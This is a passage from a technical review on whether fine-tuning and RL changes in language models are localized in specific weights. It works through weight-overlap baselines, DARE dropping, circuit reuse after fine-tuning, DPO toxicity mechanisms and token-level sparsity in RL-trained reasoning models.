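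The arithmetic shows when this should work. Suppose the update changes one output of a layer by $\sum_j \Delta_j x_j$, where $x_j$ are the inputs. After random dropping and rescaling, the expected change is the same, and its variance is

$$\frac{1-q}{q} \sum_j (\Delta_j x_j)^2$$

If 4,096 changes contribute equally and in the same direction, keeping a random 10 percent of them and rescaling to compensate gives a typical error of about 5 percent of the total, and keeping 1 percent gives about 16 percent. If a single change makes the whole contribution, keeping 10 percent usually drops that change, and otherwise the rescaling makes it ten times too large. Random dropping therefore works only when the total comes from many small changes rather than mostly from a few.

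The rescaling is essential. The random grafts in RoBERTa that did badly kept at most 1 percent of the changes, at their original size, so they lacked nearly all of the movement from fine-tuning. Their poor results do not show that the weights they kept were the wrong ones.

When DARE works at a 90 percent drop rate, that is good evidence that no small set of individual weights is indispensable in that trained model. It is much weaker evidence about larger parts of the network, because random dropping leaves some changes in every layer. One layer or attention head could still be responsible for the skill if its changes are spread over so many weights that a random tenth of them is enough.

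## Whether the same weights are found again across seeds, datasets and tasks

A model can learn a skill by changing any of many sets of weights, but ordinary training might still change the same set every time. This would support localization if runs training the same skill changed the same weights and runs training other skills changed different ones. Separate RL runs from the same starting model do change many of the same weights, but this happens even when the runs teach different things, so the overlap may depend more on the starting model than on any skill.

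### Two measures of overlap

Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of weights that two runs changed, and let $p$ and $q$ be their shares of all the model's weights. The one-sided overlap

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}$$

is the share of the first run's changed weights that the second run changed too. If the runs picked weights independently and at random, it would equal $q$. Dividing by $|B|$ gives the overlap in the other direction, with a chance value of $p$.

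Jaccard overlap divides by the number of weights in at least one of the sets, so it gives a single figure for the pair. Its chance value is approximately

$$\frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

Two random masks that each keep 5 percent of the weights have an expected Jaccard overlap of 0.026, according to the pruning study *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026). For random masks that each keep 60 percent, the expected overlap is 0.43. An observed overlap of 0.43 would therefore be far above chance for the small masks but no higher than chance for the large ones.

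### What recurs between RL runs

Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice from the same Tulu model with 8 billion weights, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary choices such as the order of the training examples. Each run changed 36.7 percent of the weights, so by chance alone, about 36.7 percent of the weights changed in one run would also have changed in the other. The measured overlap was 60.5 percent of one run's changed weights and 60.6 percent of the other's.

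Another run used mathematics answers in place of Tulu's preference data and changed only 14.6 percent of the weights. Of these, 67.1 percent had also changed in the run on Tulu data, compared with 36.7 percent expected by chance. Of the weights changed in the Tulu run, 26.7 percent also changed in the mathematics run, compared with 14.6 percent expected by chance.

In their hardest test, the seed, data and algorithm all differed. Starting from a mathematics model, they compared their own DPO run with the released PRIME model. PRIME changed 59.1 percent of the weights that DPO changed, compared with 23.0 percent expected by chance. DPO changed 33.2 percent of the weights that PRIME changed, compared with 12.9 percent expected by chance. They conclude that the pretrained model may contain a subnetwork that transfers at least partly between training settings.

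Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained with RL from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, some on mathematics, some on code and some on a mixture. In one block near the middle of the network, the average Jaccard overlap between the sets of changed weights was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. A typical matrix had an overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.43 by chance. If two runs changed the same number of weights, this means that 73 percent of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 60 percent by chance. Chance overlap is high because the runs changed more than half of the weights in this block.

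The weights that changed in most of the five runs form stripes, which are rows in the query, key and value matrices of an attention block and columns in its output matrix. The rows produce the numbers that each attention head uses internally, and the columns take those numbers as input. The stripes therefore mean that the runs tended to change weights attached to the same internal dimensions of the heads. In a separate run, Zhu and colleagues found that the rows with the most changes after 240 steps still stood out after 1,200. Llama and Mistral models show similar stripes.

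This recurrence also appears without sparse rewards. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. The changed weights overlapped at 2.3 to 3.1 times the chance rate between runs that differed in algorithm, teacher or data.

### A baseline that allows for weight size

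These chance values assume that every weight is equally likely to change, but in BF16 small weights change visibly more often because of the rounding threshold that Miahi and Belilovsky describe. Two runs from the same model start with the same small weights, so they would tend to change the same ones even if they had learned nothing in common.

Suppose half the weights are small and change visibly with probability 0.65, while the other half are large and change with probability 0.084. Each run then changes 36.7 percent of the weights, the same share as in the two DPO runs. Both runs change a given small weight with probability $0.65^2$, and a given large one with probability $0.084^2$. The expected one-sided overlap is

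$$\frac{0.65^2 + 0.084^2}{0.65 + 0.084} = 0.585$$

If weights change with different probabilities, with mean $\bar{p}$ and variance $V$, two independent runs overlap by $\bar{p} + V/\bar{p}$. The usual chance value leaves out the second term. With it included, two runs with no shared skill could overlap by 58.5 percent, almost as much as the 60.5 percent overlap that Mukherjee and colleagues measured.

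The two probabilities were chosen to make the point, but a smoother model doesn't need any chosen numbers. Assume that the weights follow a normal distribution around zero, and that each run moves every weight by an independent, normally distributed amount with no preference for any part of the network. A change is visible only if it exceeds a fixed fraction of the weight's size. If the two runs visibly change shares $p$ and $q$, the share that both change is

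$$p + q - 1 + \frac{2}{\pi} \arcsin\left(\cos\frac{\pi p}{2} \, \cos\frac{\pi q}{2}\right)$$

The table applies this formula to seven published comparisons. It gives the percentage of the sparser run's changed weights that the other run also changed.

| Comparison | Uniform chance | Estimate from weight size | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, two seeds (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 36.7 | 63 | 60.5 |
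| DPO, two datasets (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 36.7 | 83 | 67.1 |
| DPO and PRIME (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 23.0 | 75 | 59.1 |
| RL and distillation, language model (Yu and colleagues) | 22.1 | 67 | 67.5 |
| RL and distillation, vision-language model (Yu and colleagues) | 33.2 | 84 | 75.0 |
| Distillation, two teachers (Yu and colleagues) | 30.2 | 76 | 78.5 |
| Distillation, two datasets (Yu and colleagues) | 30.2 | 62 | 72.3 |

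Only the last comparison is well above the estimate. Both runs in that comparison learned from the same teacher, which may have moved their weights in similar directions. For the block that Zhu and colleagues examined, the formula gives Jaccard overlaps of 0.52 to 0.57, which leaves only 0.02 to 0.04 of the measured overlap unexplained.

The formula probably overstates the effect of size. For the distilled language model in the fourth row, it implies that 48 percent of the changed weights are among the smallest tenth, but Yu and colleagues measured 37 percent. A likely reason is the fixed tolerance of $10^{-5}$, which hides some changes to very small weights. If we use the measured shares and divide the weights only into the smallest tenth and the rest, the expected overlap in that row is 35 percent. A finer division would raise this figure. So weight size accounts for some of the excess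 over chance and might account for nearly all of it.

Anyone with the model files could settle this by comparing the observed overlap with a matched baseline. The simplest baseline sorts the weights of each matrix into narrow size groups, measures how often each run changed the weights in each group, and calculates the overlap expected if the runs were independent within groups. A stricter one also shuffles the changed positions while preserving the number in each row and column, which accounts for the striped pattern of updates. Any overlap above that baseline would be specific to individual weights. However, because the stricter baseline preserves row totals, it would hide a skill carried by whole rows. Those totals therefore need a separate comparison between runs on the same task and runs on different tasks.

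### Rotating a layer without changing its function

When Zhu and colleagues rearranged two attention layers without changing their function, the overlap in those layers fell to about the chance level, as described earlier. Their method also bears on whether an individual weight can be the location of a skill. In an attention head, the value matrix $W_V$ turns each position's input into a short internal vector. The head averages these vectors over positions, and the output matrix $W_O$ writes the result to the residual stream. If $R$ is a rotation, we can replace $W_V$ with $R W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O R^\top$. Averaging does not interfere with a rotation, and

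$$W_O R^\top R \, W_V = W_O W_V$$

so the head computes exactly what it did before. But the individual weights are different. Suppose one input is connected to two internal dimensions by weights of 0.02 and 0.0005. A rotation by 45 degrees turns them into weights of about 0.0145 and 0.0138. With steps of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ in one direction, the original weights would change visibly after about 20 steps and 1 step. The rotated weights would both need about 10.

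They applied such a rotation in layer 25 of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, and also shuffled the order of the heads in layer 20.

Shuffling the heads is less informative than the rotation in layer 25, because it moves each head together with its function. Even a skill that belonged to one head would show up at a new position. Undoing the shuffle before comparing the masks would test whether the changes had moved with the heads. In the rotation, every head keeps its place and function but its weights take different values, and training then changes different entries. Individual entries are therefore a poor guide to where a skill is located, since which ones change depends on the coordinates in which the same function is written. The head as a whole could still be important to the skill, because rotating its internal dimensions does not move anything to another head.

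The intervention shows that the pretrained weights cause the recurring pattern, whether the explanation is weight size or a deeper preference. The pattern can help predict which weights will change visibly.

The recurrence of the same weights across mathematics and code points to the starting model the runs share, rather than to localized function. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in sensitivity, with the weights that matter least for one task consistently among those that matter least for others. A mask can therefore recur because it reflects the pretrained model, regardless of what the model learns during fine-tuning.

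Yu and colleagues tested whether a mask from one kind of training is useful for another. They repeated the distillation while training only the weights that RL had changed. This worked, but generally less well than training the weights that distillation itself had changed. On two mathematics competitions, distillation's own mask reached 35.1 percent accuracy, full training 35.5 and a random mask of equal size 32.9. Because all runs used the same training settings, the learning rate may have been too low for the random mask.

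### The same positions, but different directions

If two runs stored the same skill in the same place, we would expect them to change the weights there in compatible ways. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared both the positions and the directions of updates. Two of its models had learned mathematics by RL from the same 7-billion-weight model, changing 14.3 and 23.3 percent of its weights. The same 11.5 percent of weights changed in both runs, which is 81 percent of those changed in the sparser run, compared with the 23 percent expected by chance.

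Of the weights that both runs changed, 49 percent (5.6 percent of all weights) moved in opposite directions, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Wu and colleagues also found that the two runs' updates were nearly orthogonal in every layer, with cosine similarities close to zero. The runs thus tended to change the same weights, but in unrelated directions. We would expect this if the starting model determined which weights were easy to change visibly and each run then moved them in its own direction.

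The result is different for two smaller models, one trained on mathematics and the other on code. They had changed 18.5 percent of the weights in common, and only about a tenth of these moved in opposite directions. The models may have learned something in common, but such close agreement would also arise if they shared part of their training, for example if one had started from the other. Both are among the five models that Zhu and colleagues compared, so it would be worth checking that those runs are independent.

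Merging two models and scoring the result tests whether their weights are compatible. The simplest method averages the weights. The two 7-billion-weight RL models averaged 89.1 percent on GSM8K and 76.3 percent on MATH when tested separately, but the merged model scored 82.4 and 63.0. For two SFT models, merging raised the scores from 86.5 to 94.2 on GSM8K and from 58.5 to 71.9 on MATH. Wu and colleagues conclude that independent RL runs find separate "shortcuts" that do not combine well, whereas SFT runs end in compatible regions.

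The contrast is less consistent among their smaller models, where averaging two SFT models lowered the MATH score from 49.0 to 45.3. Lost training alone also can't easily explain the merged RL model's low score, because its starting model had scored 71.5 on MATH. The two halved updates may interfere with each other, or the merged model may format its answers in a way that the scoring handles badly. Interference does seem to matter, because the MATH score rose to 70.8 when Wu and colleagues kept only the more sensitive model's change wherever the updates conflicted and also dropped some of the smaller changes. Without the rule for conflicts, the score was 63.5.

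Orthogonal updates don't prove that two runs learned different functions. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) compares models fine-tuned from different seeds to classify satellite images or textures. Their low-rank updates had a cosine similarity of 0.14 to 0.24, but they changed how strongly the models associated images with text prompts in similar ways, with agreement of 0.93 to 0.97.

*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) reports an even larger gap between weight similarity and functional similarity in models that predict brain activity. Updates from different seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.026, while the changes in the models' predictions correlated at 0.934. The weight similarity was low partly because the method confined each run's update to different random directions. Agreement between the runs' effects on the model grew with depth, from 0.15 for the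 output of a single module to 0.60 after sixteen layers and 0.86 where the model's features were read out. The runs produced nearly the same function with almost unrelated weight changes, so the location and direction of those changes could not have been specific to the function.

### Stability in supervised fine-tuning

For ordinary SFT, the overlap between the weights changed in different runs is not very informative. If two runs each change 90 percent of the weights, 90 percent of the weights changed in one run would be expected to change in the other by chance. Researchers therefore compare the main directions of the updates, or masks that select important parts.

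*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* compares fine-tuning updates in models whose weights were stored in FP32, so that rounding could not hide the changes. For each matrix, it measures how much the 16 strongest output directions of two updates overlap, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones score 0.02 to 0.04. Two runs on the same kind of data, with different seeds and samples, scored 0.26 to 0.32 for a Qwen model and 0.34 to 0.51 for a SmolLM2 model. Runs on different kinds of data scored 0.20 to 0.22 for Qwen and 0.12 to 0.13 for SmolLM2. The overlap therefore depends partly on the data, especially in SmolLM2, but much of it remains in Qwen when the data changes.

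The same paper includes a control that keeps the training text but removes the consistent preference. It trains the Qwen model with DPO, then repeats the training with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. The real run learned to favour the better answer in 65 percent of new pairs, while the control stayed at chance. Yet their updates overlapped by 0.27, almost as much as those of two real runs with different seeds (0.28). Although half of the control's pairs were unaltered and the real run learned only a modest preference, nearly all of the recurring directions came from training on these texts, not from learning the preference. Someone comparing only the two real runs might have concluded that the preference itself had a stable location.

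Masks that select weights by importance are often unstable too. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) compares which attention heads survive pruning in BERT, an early language model, after fine-tuning with five seeds. Agreement was weak, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.15 to 0.32, where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) searches GPT-2 for weights whose removal suppresses chosen facts. Of the weights selected with at least one of three seeds, only about 3.7 percent were selected with all three. These masks select pretrained weights rather than changes from fine-tuning, but they show that repeated searches can succeed without selecting the same weights.

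The important weights can also shift during a single run. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026) tracks a mask of important weights through SFT and finds that its overlap with the initial mask falls below 50 percent by the end of training. The mask changes most in the upper layers. The paper also reports fairly low overlap between tasks, but that is hard to interpret on its own because overlap can fall below 50 percent even within one task.

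### Regions for different tasks in one model

The best evidence for localization comes from comparing tasks within a single update. Panigrahi and colleagues used SGD to fine-tune RoBERTa on eight tasks at once, then learned a separate mask over that update for each task, starting from an empty mask. The weight sizes, rounding and values in $\Delta$ were the same for every task, so differences between the masks had to come from the tasks or the search.

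The masks for different tasks were almost disjoint. Masks for similar tasks overlapped slightly more than others, including those for two sentiment tasks, SST-2 and CR, and for two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, SNLI and MNLI. Even a small overlap can be far above chance, because masks this small are expected to share very few weights.

The effects of the grafts are stronger evidence than the overlap. A graft for one task improved that task and a few related ones, but generally not the others. Sometimes the benefit went only one way. MRPC and QQP are both paraphrase tasks, and the MRPC graft helped with QQP, but the QQP graft did not help with MRPC. When Panigrahi and colleagues combined the masks for a group of tasks, the graft retained about 70 percent of the group's accuracy gains and did little for unrelated tasks. Ten more steps of mask training raised the share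 retained to about 80 percent.

This specificity also appeared when they trained on all the tasks with AdamW, even though AdamW updates for single tasks had contained no good sparse grafts. They suggest that having to perform several tasks encourages a model to separate them. If so, localization depends partly on what else the model is learning, so a skill could be localized after joint training but spread out when the model learns it alone.

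Panigrahi and colleagues also used the masks to train a model on three tasks in sequence. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the first task, question answering, fell from 88.0 to 67.5 percent after all three. When they trained each new task only in its own region, excluding weights that belonged to earlier tasks, accuracy on the first task was 86.5 percent. The regions are therefore useful for keeping tasks apart, but the method protects the first task by design, since later training cannot change its weights and each evaluation resets the regions of later tasks to their pretrained values. Other non-overlapping regions might work as well if the model could learn the tasks in them.

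The multi-task experiment did not measure how much two masks for the same task overlap. Panigrahi and colleagues could have repeated each search on the same update with a different sample of training examples. If two masks for SST-2 overlapped heavily while masks for different tasks did not, the search would be finding a stable region for sentiment. If the two SST-2 masks were nearly disjoint too, and each still improved only sentiment tasks, the update would contain several interchangeable sets of changes for that skill. The skills would then be separable even though none of them had a single location.

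## How a small weight change acts through the rest of the network

Even if every training run changed the same weights, other weights might do most of the computing behind the skill.

### What one changed weight contributes

Take a weight $W_{ij}$ that connects a layer's input $x_j$ to its output $y_i$. As noted earlier, changing the weight by $\delta$ changes $y_i$ by $\delta x_j$. Let $f$ be some measure of the final output, such as the log-probability of the right answer. If $\delta$ is small, the change in $f$ is approximately

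$$x_j \cdot \delta \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i}$$

Only $\delta$ describes the change in the weight itself. The earlier layers produce $x_j$ from the text, and the gradient depends on how the later layers process $y_i$. If $\delta$ is 0.001, then $f$ changes by one millionth when the input is 0.01 and the gradient is 0.1. When the input is 5 and the gradient is 2, $f$ changes by 0.01, ten thousand times as much. Because the input and gradient both vary with the text, the same changed weight can matter in an algebra problem and have no effect in a recipe.

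Tiny changes to many weights can also add up. Suppose 4,096 weights, each of size 0.02 and random sign, feed one output, and every input is 1 or −1. The output typically has a magnitude of about 1.3. If training moves each weight by 0.0001 in the direction that matches its input's sign, the output moves by 0.41, almost a third of its typical magnitude. Each weight has moved by only half a percent, and the cosine similarity between the old and new weights is above 0.9999. If the changes had random signs, the output would typically move by only 0.006. The larger effect occurs because the changes match the inputs, and no small group of the 4,096 weights is responsible for it.

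### Changes that act together

The formula handles one change at a time, but changes in successive layers multiply. In the earlier two-weight network, $y = w_2 \cdot w_1 \cdot x$ with both weights equal to 1, doubling either weight gives $y = 2x$, so here too we can't tell from the model's behaviour which weight training changed.

Suppose training raises both weights from 1 to 1.5. The output becomes $2.25x$, a gain of $1.25x$. Raising one weight alone gives $1.5x$, a gain of $0.5x$. The two separate gains add up to $x$, and the remaining $0.25x$ appears only when both weights change, so it can't be attributed to either weight alone.

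Because of this interaction, grafting and reverting give different estimates of a weight's contribution. Grafting one of the changes adds $0.5x$, or 40 percent of the gain. Reverting one lowers the output from $2.25x$ to $1.5x$, which removes 60 percent of the gain. We could divide the extra $0.25x$ equally between the weights, but that would be a convention rather than a finding about the network.

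Interactions between weight changes can grow with depth. In a chain of 36 weights that multiply a signal in turn, raising all of them by 2 percent increases the output by about 104 percent, while the increases from raising each one alone add up to 72 percent. The effect is less extreme in real transformers because the residual stream lets signals bypass blocks, and because some changes make others redundant. The weight files alone do not show how large these interactions are.

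### Old circuits in fine-tuned models

To find where a fine-tuned model computes something, researchers have to examine its activations as well as its weights. In an early example, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of which object is where. They described seven boxes and their contents to models, then asked what one box contained. Llama-7B was right 66 percent of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82 percent.

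In the original Llama-7B, Prakash and colleagues found a circuit (a set of components that together perform a task) of 72 attention heads. Some find the position of the right object in the text, others pass that position on, and a final group uses it to fetch the object's name. The researchers then tested the same heads in each fine-tuned model, replacing the output of every other head with its average and leaving the MLP blocks intact. The table gives accuracy in percent.

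| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | Llama's 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | not fine-tuned | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82 | 72 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored at most 1 percent. The old circuit therefore still works after fine-tuning, retaining 88 to 97 percent of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. But it accounts for less of the improvement. In the arithmetic models, its 72 heads gained 6 or 7 points while the whole model gained 16. Separate searches in those two models found larger circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all the original ones. The additional heads performed the same functions as the old ones, so fine-tuning seems to have extended the existing method rather than replaced it.

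Prakash and colleagues also introduced cross-model activation patching. They ran Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model on the same text and copied the outputs of selected heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama. Copying from the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Copying from the heads that pass on the position also greatly improved Llama's accuracy.

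Unlike grafting, this kind of patching copies activations rather than weights. The outputs of the name-fetching heads already include the effects of weight changes in earlier layers, so patching them could restore the full gain even if training had left those heads' own weights unchanged. The experiment shows that the improvement is present by the time these heads produce their outputs, but not which weights produced it. Grafting only those heads' weight changes into Llama would test whether those changes are enough to produce the gain.

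### When the change is localized but the skill is not

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used small transformers whose abilities they could control. They pretrained a model to count letters in a string, nearly always the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count the letter b. In some experiments, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

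When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the model at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's and damaged its new ability to count b's. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could still recover the number of a's from the intermediate layers. They call the added part a wrapper, meaning a small transformation of an ability the model already had.

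In this case, fine-tuning did make a localized change. A few neurons were responsible for the new behaviour, and deleting them removed it. But the model still relied on its pretrained weights to count. Someone who found those neurons by ablation would have correctly located the change, but would be wrong to conclude that the counting took place there.

Jain and colleagues found similar reuse in models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to avoid plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. In two models, the first round reduced twists to 12 percent of stories, and 300 steps of the second round raised them to 69 and 81 percent. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12 percent but reached only 44 percent. The first two models' faster relearning suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed the ability without deleting it.

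Fine-tuning sometimes changes the old computation. In one model, training with a higher learning rate on data without the shortcut changed which letters the attention heads attended to. Whether a model reuses an ability depends partly on how useful that ability is for the new task and on how far training can move the weights.

### A small shift across many neurons

Reuse can also occur without a compact wrapper. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium write less toxic text. Before training, they had found MLP neurons whose outputs make insults and obscenities more likely. DPO reduced the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but the weights barely changed. The cosine similarity between the weights before and after training was above 0.99 throughout the model, including in the toxic neurons.

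Those neurons became less active because small weight changes across many neurons in earlier layers had shifted their input, the residual stream, away from the patterns that activate them. In the earlier example, slight changes to 4,096 weights add up to a substantial shift in the same way. To show that the model could still produce toxic text, Lee and colleagues multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score returned to 0.458.

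In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found that this account was incomplete. In four models, they took the 256 neurons most closely associated with toxicity and set their activations to the average values they had after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these neurons' activations, the intervention should have reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO did. It produced 24 percent of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 medium, 17 percent in Mistral 7B, 3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5 percent in Gemma 2 2B.

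Most of the reduction in toxicity came from slight shifts across all the MLP neurons. Between 52 and 58 percent of the neurons shifted against toxicity and the rest shifted towards it, leaving a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues patched only the neurons that had shifted against toxicity, they reduced it more than DPO did in two models and by a similar amount in the other two. But these neurons make up more than half of the MLP neurons, so the result hardly localizes the effect.

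The two studies are compatible. Multiplying the input weights of seven neurons by ten can make a model toxic again regardless of how fine-tuning reduced its toxicity. Restoring a behaviour through a few neurons therefore does not show that fine-tuning suppressed it through those same neurons.

### Reuse in reasoning models

These experiments used models that are small or old by current standards, and none examined RLVR. Later work on reasoning models also finds extensive reuse, though the amount seems to depend on the training method.

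Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution, write "Wait" and try something else, which researchers call backtracking. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version fine-tuned on another model's reasoning. They ran the base model on text from the reasoning model and subtracted its average activations from its activations just before the text backtracked. Adding this difference to the reasoning model's activations reliably triggered backtracking, but adding it to the base model's did not.

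The base model therefore already computed a signal related to backtracking, and fine-tuning changed how the model responded to it. The weights that produce the signal need not have changed. This only partly explains backtracking, because the signal was often present without backtracking and backtracking sometimes occurred without the signal. Ward and colleagues also tested only one reasoning model.

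Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce the gains from reasoning training without changing the base model's weights. The base model generated the text while the reasoning model processed it. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, a classifier used the reasoning model's activations to choose a type of reasoning step, such as checking a result. The researchers then added a vector for that type of step to the base model's activations. Each pair of models had only 5 to 15 such vectors.

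For four models trained with RL, this procedure closed about 76 percent of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models while steering only 5 to 12 percent of the tokens. It raised a 32-billion-weight model's accuracy on GSM8K from 69.5 to 95.5 percent, compared with 97.2 percent for the RL-trained model. For five models trained wholly or partly on demonstrations from other models, it closed only about 11 percent of the gap.

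Controls on two of the RL-trained models support the method. The full procedure recovered about 77 percent of the gap for both, choosing the type of step at random recovered 20 to 28 percent, and random vectors made the base model worse. But the RL-trained model determined when to intervene, and the researchers had trained the vectors to predict its next tokens. The experiment therefore shows that unchanged weights can carry out much of the reasoning when they receive the right signals, but not which changed weights produce those signals. Recovery was low for the other five models, perhaps because they learned new procedures or because the method failed to find suitable vectors.

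*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct successor to the entity-tracking work and concerns RLVR. It studies Qwen3 models, which have two modes. In thinking mode, the model reasons at length before answering. In direct mode, the prompt includes an empty block where the reasoning would go, and the model answers more directly. The researchers trained the models with GRPO on mathematics in direct mode only. The 8-billion-weight model's accuracy on 90 competition problems rose from 17 to 43 percent, and its average answer grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. The original model already scored 74 percent in thinking mode.

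To test whether RL had partly switched on the existing mode, the researchers used the original model to find the eight directions in each layer's activations that best separated the two modes. As the RL-trained model wrote its answers, they replaced its activations along these directions with the original model's. They also did the reverse, replacing the original model's activations along these directions with the RL-trained model's. The table shows how much of the RL gain each intervention removed or transferred.

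| Directions exchanged | Gain removed from the RL model | Gain transferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight that separate the modes | 75% | 50% |
| Eight with the largest variation | 22% | 25% |
| Eight random | −3% | 10% |

These percentages are rough because each condition had only 180 answers. The difference between 75 and 50 percent could be noise or the result of interactions like the one in the two-weight chain, where removing a change has a larger effect than adding it alone.

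Part of the RL effect also passes through a few attention heads. Zhu and colleagues copied the output of one head at a time from the RL-trained model into the original. In the 8-billion-weight model, copying a single head's output produced 44 percent of the shift towards thinking mode. That head was among the 0.2 percent of heads that attend most strongly to the empty reasoning block. Preventing the top 5 percent of heads in the original model from attending to this block moved the activations 78 percent of the way to thinking mode, compared with 3 percent for random heads.

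But the training had used LoRA to adjust every linear layer. A change spread throughout the network can therefore have a large effect through one head that pretraining had already made important. As in entity tracking, the copied output includes the effects of earlier layers, so the result does not show that the weight changes responsible are in that head.

Zhu and colleagues also multiplied the whole RL update by factors greater than 1. With a factor of 3, the model ended its reasoning with the marker that closes a thinking block in about half of its answers, although the prompt had already closed the block. Accuracy peaked at 72 percent, below the original model's 74 percent in thinking mode. The update seems to move the model towards an ability it already had. This may not hold for models without a separate thinking mode.

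Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, put more emphasis on new components. They compared circuits before and after reasoning training and found many attention heads that were part of the circuit only afterwards. After training on another model's reasoning, the circuit kept about two thirds of its original heads and gained many new ones. GRPO added fewer heads, and some of these dropped out of the circuit later in training.

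Some of this difference could come from the method, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest connections, so a head can seem new because its score has just passed the cutoff. Park and colleagues also gave each model text in the style it would normally write, so a head might enter the circuit because the text changed. Running both models on both kinds of text would separate the effect of training from the effect of style.

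The ablation results are mixed. Disabling new heads in a 1.5-billion-weight model lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition from 30.0 to 26.6 percent, a difference of one problem out of 30. In a 7-billion-weight model, disabling the new heads raised accuracy from 40.0 to 53.3 percent. These results don't establish that the new heads carry the skill, but they don't rule it out either, because other components can compensate for a missing head.

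*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) more directly distinguishes where training changes a model from where the model produces its answer. It examines an RL-trained model that chooses moves in a game played with X and O. Training reorganized the activations in the middle layers, but steering the activations never switched the model's output between X moves and O moves, at any layer or strength. Random vectors of the same size did disrupt the output at extreme strengths, so the intervention could affect the computation. The paper concludes that the model did not produce its answer in the middle layers that training reshaped.

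### Few changed tokens

RLVR also leaves a model's next-token probabilities nearly unchanged at most positions. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by different RL methods, SimpleRL and DAPO. At each position in an RL model's answers, they measured how much its next-token probabilities differed from the base model's. The difference was close to zero at more than 98 percent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 percent for DAPO.

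To see how much the remaining positions matter, they let one model write an answer but used the other model's token wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a threshold. After a set number of swaps, the first model finished the answer alone. The table shows roughly how many swaps it took to recover or erase the RL gain on the 2024 AIME, counting only swaps that changed the token.

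| Model writing the answer | Source of swapped tokens | Swaps per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Some recovery is guaranteed, because taking every differing token from the RL model would reproduce that model's answer, just as grafting every changed weight rebuilds the fine-tuned model. The experiment is informative because so few swaps are enough. Each swapped token becomes part of the text that the base model reads next, so one swap can redirect a long stretch of reasoning that the base model writes with its original weights.

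The RL model also usually preferred tokens that the base model already ranked highly. Even at positions where the two models differed substantially, the RL model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80 percent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 percent for SimpleRL.

This is sparsity in the output, and it doesn't identify the weights that cause it. The RL model uses all its weights to compute probabilities at every position, including those where the models agree. A dense update could produce the same pattern, because the same change in scores shifts probabilities much more where the model is uncertain. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the preferred token's score by 0.5 relative to the alternatives at every position. If the token's probability was 99.9 percent, it falls to 99.8 percent. If it was 50 percent, it falls to 38 percent.

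Meng and colleagues found that the model was already confident at most of the positions with little change. Confidence cannot be the whole explanation, because DAPO also changed some confident predictions, and SFT changed token probabilities more broadly than RL did.

RL updates also change fewer of the stored weights than SFT updates do, but this may not be why so few tokens change. Training the same model with and without BF16 rounding would test this. If the weight update became dense without rounding while changed tokens stayed just as rare, the token sparsity would not depend on the weight sparsity.

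## How self-repair distorts ablation tests of an update

Researchers use ablation tests to find the part of a network that carries a skill. They remove one part, run the model again and take the loss of behaviour as the part's importance. That loss can be much smaller or larger than the part's own contribution, because the rest of the network still runs and responds to the removal.

### What each kind of ablation removes

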